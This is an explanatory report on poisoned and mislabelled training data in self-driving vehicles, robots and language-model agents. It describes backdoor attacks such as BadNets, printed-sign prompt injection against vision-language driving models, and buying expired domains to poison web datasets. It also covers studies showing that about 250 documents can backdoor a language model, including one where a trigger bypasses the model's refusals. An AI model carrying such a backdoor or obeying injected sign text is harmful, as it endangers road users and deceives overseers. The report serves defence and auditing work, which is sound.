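# Security failures and privacy leaks caused by poisoned or anomalous training data in autonomous systems

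## What a dataset anomaly is and how training turns it into a failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a self-driving vehicle, robot or software agent, that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human direction. These systems get much of their behaviour from machine learning. Engineers collect records of what the system should recognise or do, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match those records. The dataset takes the place of the written rules in ordinary software, so a few bad records can have the effect of a bad rule.

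A dataset anomaly is a record, or group of records, that differs from what the dataset's owners meant to include. It may be planted or accidental. It can cause a security failure, in which the system acts wrongly, or a privacy leak, in which outsiders learn confidential information about the training records. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) attributes much of the exposure to scale. As models need more data, organisations automate and outsource its curation, and no trustworthy person supervises the collection.

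### How vehicles, robots and software agents learn

A self-driving vehicle captures the scene with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (laser ranging). Software filters and aligns the readings, machine-learning models detect and classify the objects in them, and the results go to planning and control (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*). Most of these models learn from labelled examples, such as an image of a junction with a box around the stop sign labelled "stop sign". Some vehicles and robots also use a world model, which learns from recordings of how earlier scenes changed to predict how a new one will change. The planner uses these predictions to choose an action.

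Robots often learn from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains a policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to copy the actions recorded while a person or another controller did the task. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. Few teams train one from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In open-source robotics, that dataset may have many contributors. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) starts from this situation, in which a single malicious contributor can add poisoned recordings to a shared dataset.

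A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions carried out well, which for an agent can include whole sequences of tool calls. The training text itself supplies the right answers, so the model can learn from any sentence in it, including one that contains a password.

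All three kinds of training lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers, averaged over the records. The procedure does not depend on why a record is in the dataset.

### Planted and accidental anomalies

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training records to alter what the model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, treats poisoning as an attack on the training stage and excludes accidental flaws. Anyone protecting a dataset has to consider those flaws too, because a batch that a contractor mislabelled by accident enters the loss in the same way as one that an attacker mislabelled on purpose. The difference is that an attacker knows which condition sets off the fault and can bring it about at a chosen moment.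 It may also be impossible to tell deliberate faults from accidental ones afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

The form of an anomaly is a better guide to the kind of harm than its origin.

| Form | Example | Effect in training | Usual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
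| Wrong label | A warning sign labelled as a stop sign | Pulls the model towards a wrong answer; scattered errors partly cancel out | Security: lower accuracy |
| Recurring trigger | The same sticker on many signs, always with the same wrong label | Offers a consistent pattern to learn | Security: a backdoor |
| Outlier | One clip of an overturned lorry in fog | Has few similar records, so the model may fit it individually | Either: odd behaviour in rare scenes, or memorised detail |
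| Duplicate | One clip uploaded 40 times | Counts 40 times in the average loss | Mostly privacy; also strengthens any poison it carries |
| Personal data or credential | A readable face, or a password in a log file | The model may retain the content | Privacy |

A backdoor is a learned rule that produces a chosen behaviour, called the payload, when a trigger is present and leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. The trigger can be an object, phrase, state or condition. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks on robots and simulated agents that use images or words as triggers, and others that use a particular state of the machine, a trajectory or a feature of the environment. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025) reports that minimal, simple edits to a set of demonstrations were enough to plant a backdoor in the policies trained on it.

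In plain label flipping, an attacker assigns wrong labels without adding a trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classes this as an indiscriminate attack because it lowers overall accuracy, and distinguishes it from targeted attacks such as backdoors. Label flipping is also easier to notice than backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues observe that it may need a large percentage of poisoned samples, and that attacks which degrade a whole model usually show up in its standard performance figures.

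Checking the labels by eye does not rule out poisoning, however. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the content of the records, and every altered record still has a label that looks correct. This suits an attacker who can submit data but does not control its labels. The taxonomy's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus signatures supply the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors that also change the labels.

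Privacy leaks come from records that the model fits too closely. An ordinary clip of an empty road resembles thousands of others, so a general rule covers it. No general rule predicts a random password, so the model can lower its loss on one only by storing something close to the password itself. Repetition makes this worse, because a record that appears 40 times has 40 times the weight in the average loss. Some memorisation may be necessary for good performance. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) cites experimental work suggesting that a large part of real data consists of atypical examples, which a model has to memorise to do well on new examples. An outsider can exploit memorisation through membership inference (working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data) or training-data extraction (recovering the content of training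 records from a model's outputs). Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a trained model reveals, addresses both.

### Why a backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact

A hypothetical delivery company trains its vans' vision model on 1,000,000 labelled driving clips. In 250 of them, a stop sign has a small sticker on it and is wrongly labelled "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and driving past the sign without stopping is the payload. The poisoning rate, the share of training records that are poisoned, is 0.025%.

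Write p for the poisoning rate and θ for the model's adjustable parameters. The average loss over the whole dataset then splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − p) × L_clean(θ) + p × L_trig(θ)

L_clean is the average loss on the 999,750 clean clips, and L_trig is the average loss on the 250 clips with the sticker. In the fleet's case, their weights are 0.99975 and 0.00025. The second weight matters despite its size because training can lower L_trig without raising L_clean.

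It need not. Suppose that a model f already does well on the clean clips. Now imagine a model g that gives the same output as f on every clip, except that it outputs "speed limit" whenever a stop sign carries the sticker. No clean clip contains the sticker, so f and g agree on all 999,750 of them and L_clean is identical for both. On the other 250 clips g matches the recorded label and f does not. The total loss of g is therefore lower than that of f by

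p × (L_trig(f) − L_trig(g)),

which is always greater than zero. A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. If f gives "speed limit" a probability of 1% on the stickered signs, its loss there is about 4.6. If g gives it 97%, its loss is about 0.03. Multiplied by 0.00025, the difference comes to roughly 0.001. That is a small gain, but no clean record pulls the other way.

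A trigger works because honest data contain few or no examples of it. If the dataset also held 5,000 correctly labelled clips of stop signs with the same sticker, only 250 of the 5,250 clips with the sticker would carry the label "speed limit". A model that could not otherwise tell the clips apart would do best to give that label a probability of about 4.8%, so it would still read the sign as a stop sign.

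The argument also assumes that the model can learn the extra rule. Manoj and Blum formalized this condition as memorization capacity, which is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model can attach arbitrary labels while still classifying real data correctly. They proved that a successful backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one with valid triggers, and that none exists if the capacity is zero.

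In their linear example, each input has d numerical features, but real data vary along only s independent directions among them. A trigger can push an input along one of the d − s unused directions. The model's weight on that direction can take any value without changing its answer on any clean input, so the capacity is at least d − s. In a comparable linear problem where the data fill the whole input region, no such direction exists, and the capacity is zero. The proofs cover two-class problems and a learner that finds the rule with the lowest training error, which simplifies how engineers train deep networks. In that setting, the poisoned share of the training data can be vanishingly small if the number of poisoned examples is large enough.

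Training may never reach a lower loss even if one exists, so the question is partly empirical. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that in most cases the loss on poisoned samples falls much faster than the loss on clean ones, and that the gap grows with the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. BadNets, the oldest of these attacks, is an exception. Models learned its poisoned samples more slowly than the clean ones, but the attack still had a high success rate once training was finished.

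Suppose the fleet's 250 clips were enough, and an evaluator tests the finished model's clean accuracy, which is its performance on tests that contain no trigger. On 20,000 clean clips, the poisoned model scores 98.1%, against 98.2% for a model trained without the 250 clips, a gap that could easily be chance. Only an evaluator who already suspects the sticker would also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the payload occurs. On 500 clips of stickered stop signs, the poisoned model answers "speed limit" 470 times, a success rate of 94%, while the other model does so three times.

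A test set drawn at random from the company's own million clips would hide the fault a little better still. A set of 20,000 would include about five poisoned clips. Because their labels are also wrong, the test would count the poisoned model's misreadings as correct and a sound model's proper readings as errors. The bad clips are also hard to find directly. A detector with a false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags) of 1% would flag nearly 10,000 good clips alongside at most 250 bad ones.

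### BadNets and the origin of the idea

Poisoning is older than deep learning. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known attack, in 2006, corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both degraded the whole system. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoor poisoning attack. It considered users who outsource training or download a finished model, and who accept the result if it is accurate enough on held-out data.

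BadNets starts from a thought experiment with two networks side by side. One does the intended task, the other detects only the trigger, and a final layer switches to the attacker's answer if the trigger is present. An attacker cannot deliver this design because the user specifies the network's structure. The paper therefore tests whether a single ordinary network can do both jobs, given the right training data.

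One experiment on handwritten digits used a bright pixel in the corner as the trigger and tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images.

They then trained a sign detector on a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The detector read 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. On signs without a trigger, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose, so an evaluator who compared results class by class would have had a reason to investigate. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with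 a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence, though a single photograph is weaker evidence than a road test.

A variant of the experiment separates the effect of the sticker from the effect of the training. Here the backdoor was meant to make the network assign any marked sign to some wrong class. The yellow square lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. In the backdoored network, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present, much as the two-network picture would suggest. Part of the effect remained after the final layers were retrained to recognise Swedish signs. The retrained backdoored network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network derived from an honest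 original.

Gu and colleagues gave their attacker more power than a typical data contributor has, because the attacker ran the whole training procedure and could adjust its settings. The smallest poisoned share they highlight for the digits is 10%, which is 400 times the rate in the delivery-fleet example. BadNets showed that a backdoor can coexist with good test results, but left the question of how little poisoned data is needed to later work.

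### Attacks on a system that is already running

An attacker can use a road sign to fool a vehicle without poisoning its training data, by manipulating what the finished system perceives. Vassilev and colleagues place such attacks at the deployment stage. They note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the working system's input, since the attacker must first reach the data and later present the trigger.

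*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a run-time attack on vehicles and drones whose decisions come from a large vision-language model, which reads text in a scene as readily as it recognises objects. The attacker knows the task and the system's written instructions and can query the model, but has no access to its weights or training data. The attacker uses an automated search to find wording and colours that work across many views of the scene, and then only has to display a sign that uses them.

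With GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen output in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, a driving agent, and in 72.8% of tests in which a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. The team then used printed signs to attack a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its path, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of tests without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the blocking vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. InternVL, an open-weights model, was less susceptible, at 54.3% and 42.1% with signs in the same two positions, though it made more mistakes without a sign (17.4%). In one case GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but then cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think the way was safe.

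In both cases, the delivery fleet's incident report could describe a van driving past a stop sign that had something stuck to it. Removing the 250 clips and retraining would fix the backdoor, but not a model that treats any printed instruction as a command. For that problem, Burbano and colleagues propose adding filters that recognise injected text in images or outputs, and training the model to resist it. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by showing the same sign to a comparable model trained without the suspect records. If only the original model fails, that points to the training data as the cause.

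## Listing who can write to the training data

An investigator can retrain a model without the suspect records only if someone kept track of where each record came from. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reviewed the multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They judged it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and pretrained models it uses. An organisation can still list everyone who can add, change or remove records at each stage. The list also covers honest mistakes, because they come in through the same people and tools.

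### The stages of the data chain

The table follows a driving dataset from the camera to the next round of training. Most of it applies equally to robots and software agents.

| Stage | Who can alter records | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drivers and operators; anyone who can place an object in front of the sensors | Compare recordings of the same place from other days and vehicles; check timestamps and calibration |
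| Labelling | Annotators, contractors, developers of automatic labelling models | Get independent second labels for a sample and compare error rates by annotator |
| Storage | Staff with write access; intruders; faulty processing scripts | Compare hashes before each training run; read the signed log of changes |
| Public dataset | Contributors, maintainers, owners of the websites it links to | Compare each file with the publisher's hash at download |
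| Pretrained model | Its developer; everyone who could write to its training data; anyone who can replace the file | Verify the publisher's signature; ask what data went in; test the model's behaviour |
| Synthetic data | Authors of the simulator or generating model; suppliers of its scenes and objects | Regenerate a sample from the recorded settings; compare it with real recordings |
| Logs fed back into training | Users, bystanders, and the websites and tools that the system encounters | Keep new records separate; compare models trained with and without them |

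An attacker who can only stage scenes for the cameras could put stickers on stop signs along the delivery company's routes. The vans would record the stickers, but the labellers would still mark the signs as stop signs. To produce the 250 clips in the fleet example, the attacker also needs some influence over the labels. Without it, the attacker can only use clean-label poisoning.

Much of the labelling of driving data is now automatic. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes pipelines in which offline models label objects, lanes, traffic lights and signs. People then review the labels, which is slow because the models make unpredictable errors. Automatic labelling also concentrates write access, so a fault in the labelling model can recur in every clip it processes, rather than only in one careless contractor's batch.

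Records of who labelled what let investigators find bad data by checking far fewer examples. Suppose that one contractor labelled 5,000 of a company's million clips, including all 250 bad ones. A reviewer who checks 1,000 clips at random from the full set has only a 22% chance of seeing a bad one. If a fault report already points to that contractor, the reviewer can check 100 random clips from the contractor's batch and have a more than 99% chance of seeing one.

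The test set needs the same protection as the training set. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training, validation and test portions often cover the same places. Mapping methods scored significantly lower once researchers split the data by area. A tampered sign could also appear in both the training and test portions, and the test would then fail to reveal the fault, as in the fleet example.

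Users who download a pretrained model usually cannot see where its training data came from, which is why the IARPA programme concentrated on inspecting finished models. Developers use synthetic data to fill gaps, especially for rare or hazardous scenes. These scenes have the fewest correct records to counteract a bad one, so the simulator's settings and object library need the same access controls as the recordings.

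In the last row of the table, data from deployed systems returns to training. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which engineers collect the cases that a deployed model got wrong, send them for relabelling, retrain the model and release it again. Anyone who can cause a vehicle to make mistakes can therefore influence which scenes enter the next dataset. A software agent's logs may also contain its users' personal data, as well as web pages or messages that an outsider wrote for the agent to learn from.

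### Buying a share of a dataset through expired domains

Hundreds of early poisoning papers assumed the attacker could already write to the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider with little money could get that access in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

The main attack that Carlini and colleagues describe exploits the way maintainers distribute very large datasets. LAION-400M and COYO-700M each cover hundreds of millions of captioned images, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words. The maintainers publish only an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some owners let their domain registrations lapse, and anyone can then buy an expired domain and put a different picture at the old address. The caption in the index stays the same, so the attacker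 looks for domains whose captions already suit the purpose. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 to buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of compilation, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

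To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the team also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their servers returned an error, so nobody received a poisoned image. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they planted errors by replacing the images in far less than 0.01% of the data and leaving the captions unchanged.

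The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a SHA-256 hash of each image. This is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check, which users must turn on, to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. COYO-700M instead has perceptual hashes, which tolerate small edits to a picture and which an attacker can fool. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which appeared after the first version of the paper, came without cryptographic hashes.

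Users have a reason to leave the check off, because it also discards harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, whether someone had poisoned them or the website owner had only resized or re-encoded them.

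Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, copying them in a predictable order. A vandal could change an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the change even if a moderator reversed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this method could alter 6.5% of English articles, though they expected editing limits and account bans to reduce the figure in practice. They recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent edits.

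These findings are about access in 2022 and 2023, and domain prices and download habits will have changed since. Any dataset that is a list of links still depends on other people's websites. A robotics team that never downloads such a list may still depend on one if it uses a vision model that someone else trained on it.

### Missing and wrong labels in driving data

A driving dataset can contain thousands of errors without anyone attacking it. In early 2020 Roboflow, a computer-vision software firm, checked by hand the 15,000 images in Udacity Dataset 2, which thousands of students on a self-driving course had used. *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists*, an article by the security company Sophos, reports that Roboflow found problems in 4,986 of the images, or 33%. Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label. Some boxes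 were duplicates, some were far too large and some had nothing in them. There were no labels at all in 217 images that showed cars, lorries, street lights or pedestrians.

A missing label does more damage than a missing picture because, in ordinary training, a detector treats every unmarked area as background, so an unlabelled cyclist becomes an example of something to ignore. Roboflow's founder, Brad Dwyer, expected errors on this scale to make a model worse but had not yet measured the effect. He also said the dataset was unusually poor compared with others he had examined, and he did not think bad data had caused an Uber test vehicle to kill Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

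Udacity replied on 20 February 2020 that it had made the dataset years earlier, purely for teaching, when driving data were hard to find, and that it had never claimed the labels were complete. It added that the project had been inactive for three years and that its car had run only on a closed test track. The case shows how bad a widely used dataset can be, but it gives no evidence that a vehicle on a public road was trained on it.

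KITTI, a standard driving benchmark, has similar errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared its pedestrian labels with a new, high-quality set and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. The paper's partly automated method for finding such errors still missed up to 66% of them. The paper also found that corrections by poor annotators may introduce more errors than they remove. *AutoVDC* (2025) used a vision-language model to review KITTI's test images and reported 39 wrong labels. Some described vans as cars, and others marked objects almost completely hidden from the camera.

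Counts like these depend on the definition of an error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) distinguishes missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. Whether an error is classed as a missing box or a misaligned one depends on how much two boxes must overlap to count as the same object. An auditor comparing two datasets has to fix that threshold and a minimum object size first.

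*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study with practitioners, traces incomplete labels to unclear requirements, tired annotators and a lack of validation. The practitioners also described projects where the same mistakes returned in each new version because there was no feedback loop, and datasets that overrepresented daylight and clear weather.

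A single wrong label in a driving dataset is weak evidence of an attack, so auditors should look at how the errors are distributed. Tired annotators would not normally produce 250 errors that all involve the same sticker and have the same wrong label.

### Naturally occurring triggers

Some accidental anomalies contain no wrong labels. If an object or background nearly always occurs with one label, the model can learn to rely on that object or background to predict the label. Reese and colleagues give the example of cows that always stand on grass, and call the resulting flaws natural Trojans. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) cites a case in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where adding antlers to a picture of something else makes models more likely to call it a deer. An attacker can exploit such a cue without having altered the dataset.

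Robots can acquire the same flaw from how their demonstrations were gathered. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. In simulation, they told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

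They then fine-tuned a policy on real recordings in which camera viewpoint A was always paired with instruction C, and viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out C. The camera position had accidentally become a trigger, even though every recording was authentic and correctly labelled.

Xing and colleagues also calculated how strongly a dataset's structure ties the two together. Take an equal mix of two sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no instructions, and suppose that viewpoint and instruction vary independently within each one. The link between instruction u and viewpoint v in the combined data is

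Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4).

Here Ī is the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and instruction, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. C is the sum of four entropies, in bits, which measure how varied the instructions and viewpoints are within each sub-dataset. Viewpoint and instruction are linked because the viewpoint shows which sub-dataset a recording belongs to, and this narrows down the instruction. If each sub-dataset has a single viewpoint and a single instruction, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third. Sharing viewpoints or instructions across the sub-datasets lowers the upper limit on Ī further.

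Driving data contain similar pairings. *CausalVAD* (2026) points out that traffic lights tend to appear with pedestrian crossings, and that a model may learn to slow down at any junction if most of the braking in a dataset happens at junctions. A team can look for these pairings by counting how often each object, background and viewpoint occurs with each label or action, and recording the missing combinations.

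Someone who controls only the labels can plant a backdoor without editing any pictures, by using an everyday object already in them as the trigger. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large photograph collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that appear alongside many different classes, and found objects such as jeans, chain-link fences and wheels. These objects worked as triggers only after the researchers changed the labels of images containing them to a chosen class. When they relabelled 20% of the training images this way, models trained on Open Images gave the chosen class for 68% of pictures with the object, while clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%.

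Tao, Wang and colleagues looked for flaws that need no relabelling in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). They searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an image classifier give the same wrong answer for about 94% of 50,000 test images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a model's classification of 90% of them. The team attributed most of these flaws to the composition of the datasets, and some to model design and training methods. Many of the visual triggers were patterns constructed by a search algorithm, so they are less like everyday objects than the antlers or the camera position. The attacker also needs a copy of the model to find them.

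### What has happened outside the laboratory

Accidental faults in published driving and robot data are well documented, but confirmed poisoning is much harder to find. To see whether anyone had already poisoned datasets through expired domains, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, using a comparison that allowed for small edits, they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found more than 170 million modified images. They examined a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. The search covered one route into two datasets, so it cannot rule out poisoning elsewhere.

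Press reports often use "poisoning" for events that require different evidence than poisoned training data does. For example, security companies have found malware in public model repositories. This malware typically runs when a user opens the infected file, so it can do harm even if every training record was sound. The right check is to scan the file.

Propaganda sites that publish large volumes of text for chatbots to pick up come closer to data poisoning. But a chatbot that repeats one of their claims may have found the page through a live search. To confirm poisoning, an investigator would have to show that the text was in the training set and that the model behaves differently without it. Campaigners have also urged website owners to feed corrupted pages to AI companies' crawlers. These calls are evidence of intent, but they don't establish whether the pages got past a developer's filters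 or affected a model.

No publicly confirmed case of training-data poisoning involves a vehicle or a robot. This is only mildly reassuring, because a poisoned model can pass its ordinary tests and outsiders can rarely inspect the data behind a commercial system.

### Provenance controls and their gaps

*AI Data Security* gives the most detailed official advice on these entry routes. The US National Security Agency published it in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Much of the advice is about provenance, the record of where data came from and what happened to them afterwards.

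The agencies recommend that whoever compiles a dataset attach a hash to every raw file, and that users discard any file that no longer matches. This would catch a swapped image on an expired domain, or a clip that an intruder altered in storage. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If the delivery company hashed its 250 bad clips after a contractor had mislabelled them, the clips would pass every later check. The agencies point out that data crawled directly from the web has no trusted original to compare with.

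Digital signatures identify who approved each version of a dataset. The dataset's owner signs the original, and each person who later changes it signs the change with a private key. Someone without a key cannot pass off an altered file as an approved one. However, a signature does not show that the signer was right, and a dishonest employee or a thief with a valid key can sign bad data.

The guidance also calls for a signed, append-only ledger. Staff add an entry for each lasting change, even cropping an image, and never overwrite an old entry. They verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and audit the data if verification fails. With such a ledger, the company could have traced its bad clips to the contractor and found everything else the contractor had labelled. But the ledger would not have alerted the company to the bad clips, since the contractor's entries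 would have looked like everyone else's.

Using trusted sources reduces the number of people who can write to the training data. The agencies advise organisations to take data from authoritative sources where possible, and to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their products are free from known compromised data. This certification would not cover poison that nobody has discovered yet. Authoritative sources can also contain accidental errors, as KITTI's pedestrian labels do.

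For web-crawled data, the agencies suggest accepting a caption only if the same image and caption appear on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This does little to protect a fleet's own recordings, which exist nowhere else. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data not to use it until better trust arrangements exist. They also concede that subtle edits can look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a model. None of these controls would reveal a natural trigger, because every record involved is authentic.

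### Duties under European law

The guidance is voluntary, but the EU AI Act will make some of the same work a legal duty for providers of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires them to manage how they collect and label training, validation and test data, take account of where the data came from, and look for gaps and biases. The datasets must be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements are most relevant to accidental anomalies such as missing labels, since they apply whether or not anyone meant harm.

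Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and names data poisoning as a threat. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pretrained components. Providers of systems that continue to learn in use must also address the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Neither article sets a maximum share of bad records or prescribes a particular control, such as hashing.

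These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The two dates mostly do not apply to road vehicles. The Act leaves these to type-approval law, under which an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. Type approval already requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system under UN Regulation No. 155. Articles 10 and 15 do not bind manufacturers directly, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules on AI safety components.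 A self-driving van maker's binding duties on training data will therefore depend on those future rules.

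## Estimating how much poisoned data is enough

The AI Act sets no maximum share of bad records, and a share may be the wrong thing to limit. A larger dataset is harder to poison if the attacker needs a certain percentage of the records, but not if the attacker needs a fixed number. The delivery company's 250 bad clips are 0.025% of its one million clips, while a 1% poisoning rate would require 10,000 bad clips. If the company had ten million clips, 250 would be 0.0025% of them and 1% would be 100,000.

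### The 250-document result

The best evidence that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds (different random starting points), training 72 models in total.

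Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The team compared each model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

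A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor any of the models, but 250 worked at every model size. The last column of the table below gives approximate values read from charts by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
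|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others, even though poison made up the largest share of its data. With 500 documents the differences nearly disappeared, and all four models finished with a rise of about 355 to 460.

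In these runs, larger models were trained on larger datasets. A larger model may learn more from each example, which could hide a diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data help rule this out for the two smaller model sizes, because the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text. This is probably because the clean text, like the fleet's clean clips, does not contain the trigger.

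Souly and colleagues tested a second payload by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned passages when each batch (the group of records a model learns from in one step) contained more of them. When batches contained only poison, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000 passages. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one payload and one way of spreading the poison.

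### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Those counts are at least 5% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

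Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results:

ASR(β, n) = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a given attack success rate (ASR), the number of poisoned examples needed (β) grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size (n). Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the β needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The paper warns that many other formulas fit the same range, so this one summarizes the runs and shouldn't be used to predict much larger ones.

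The number of poisoned examples an attack needed depended more on the training settings than on the amount of clean data. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, an attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and 90 at the lowest.

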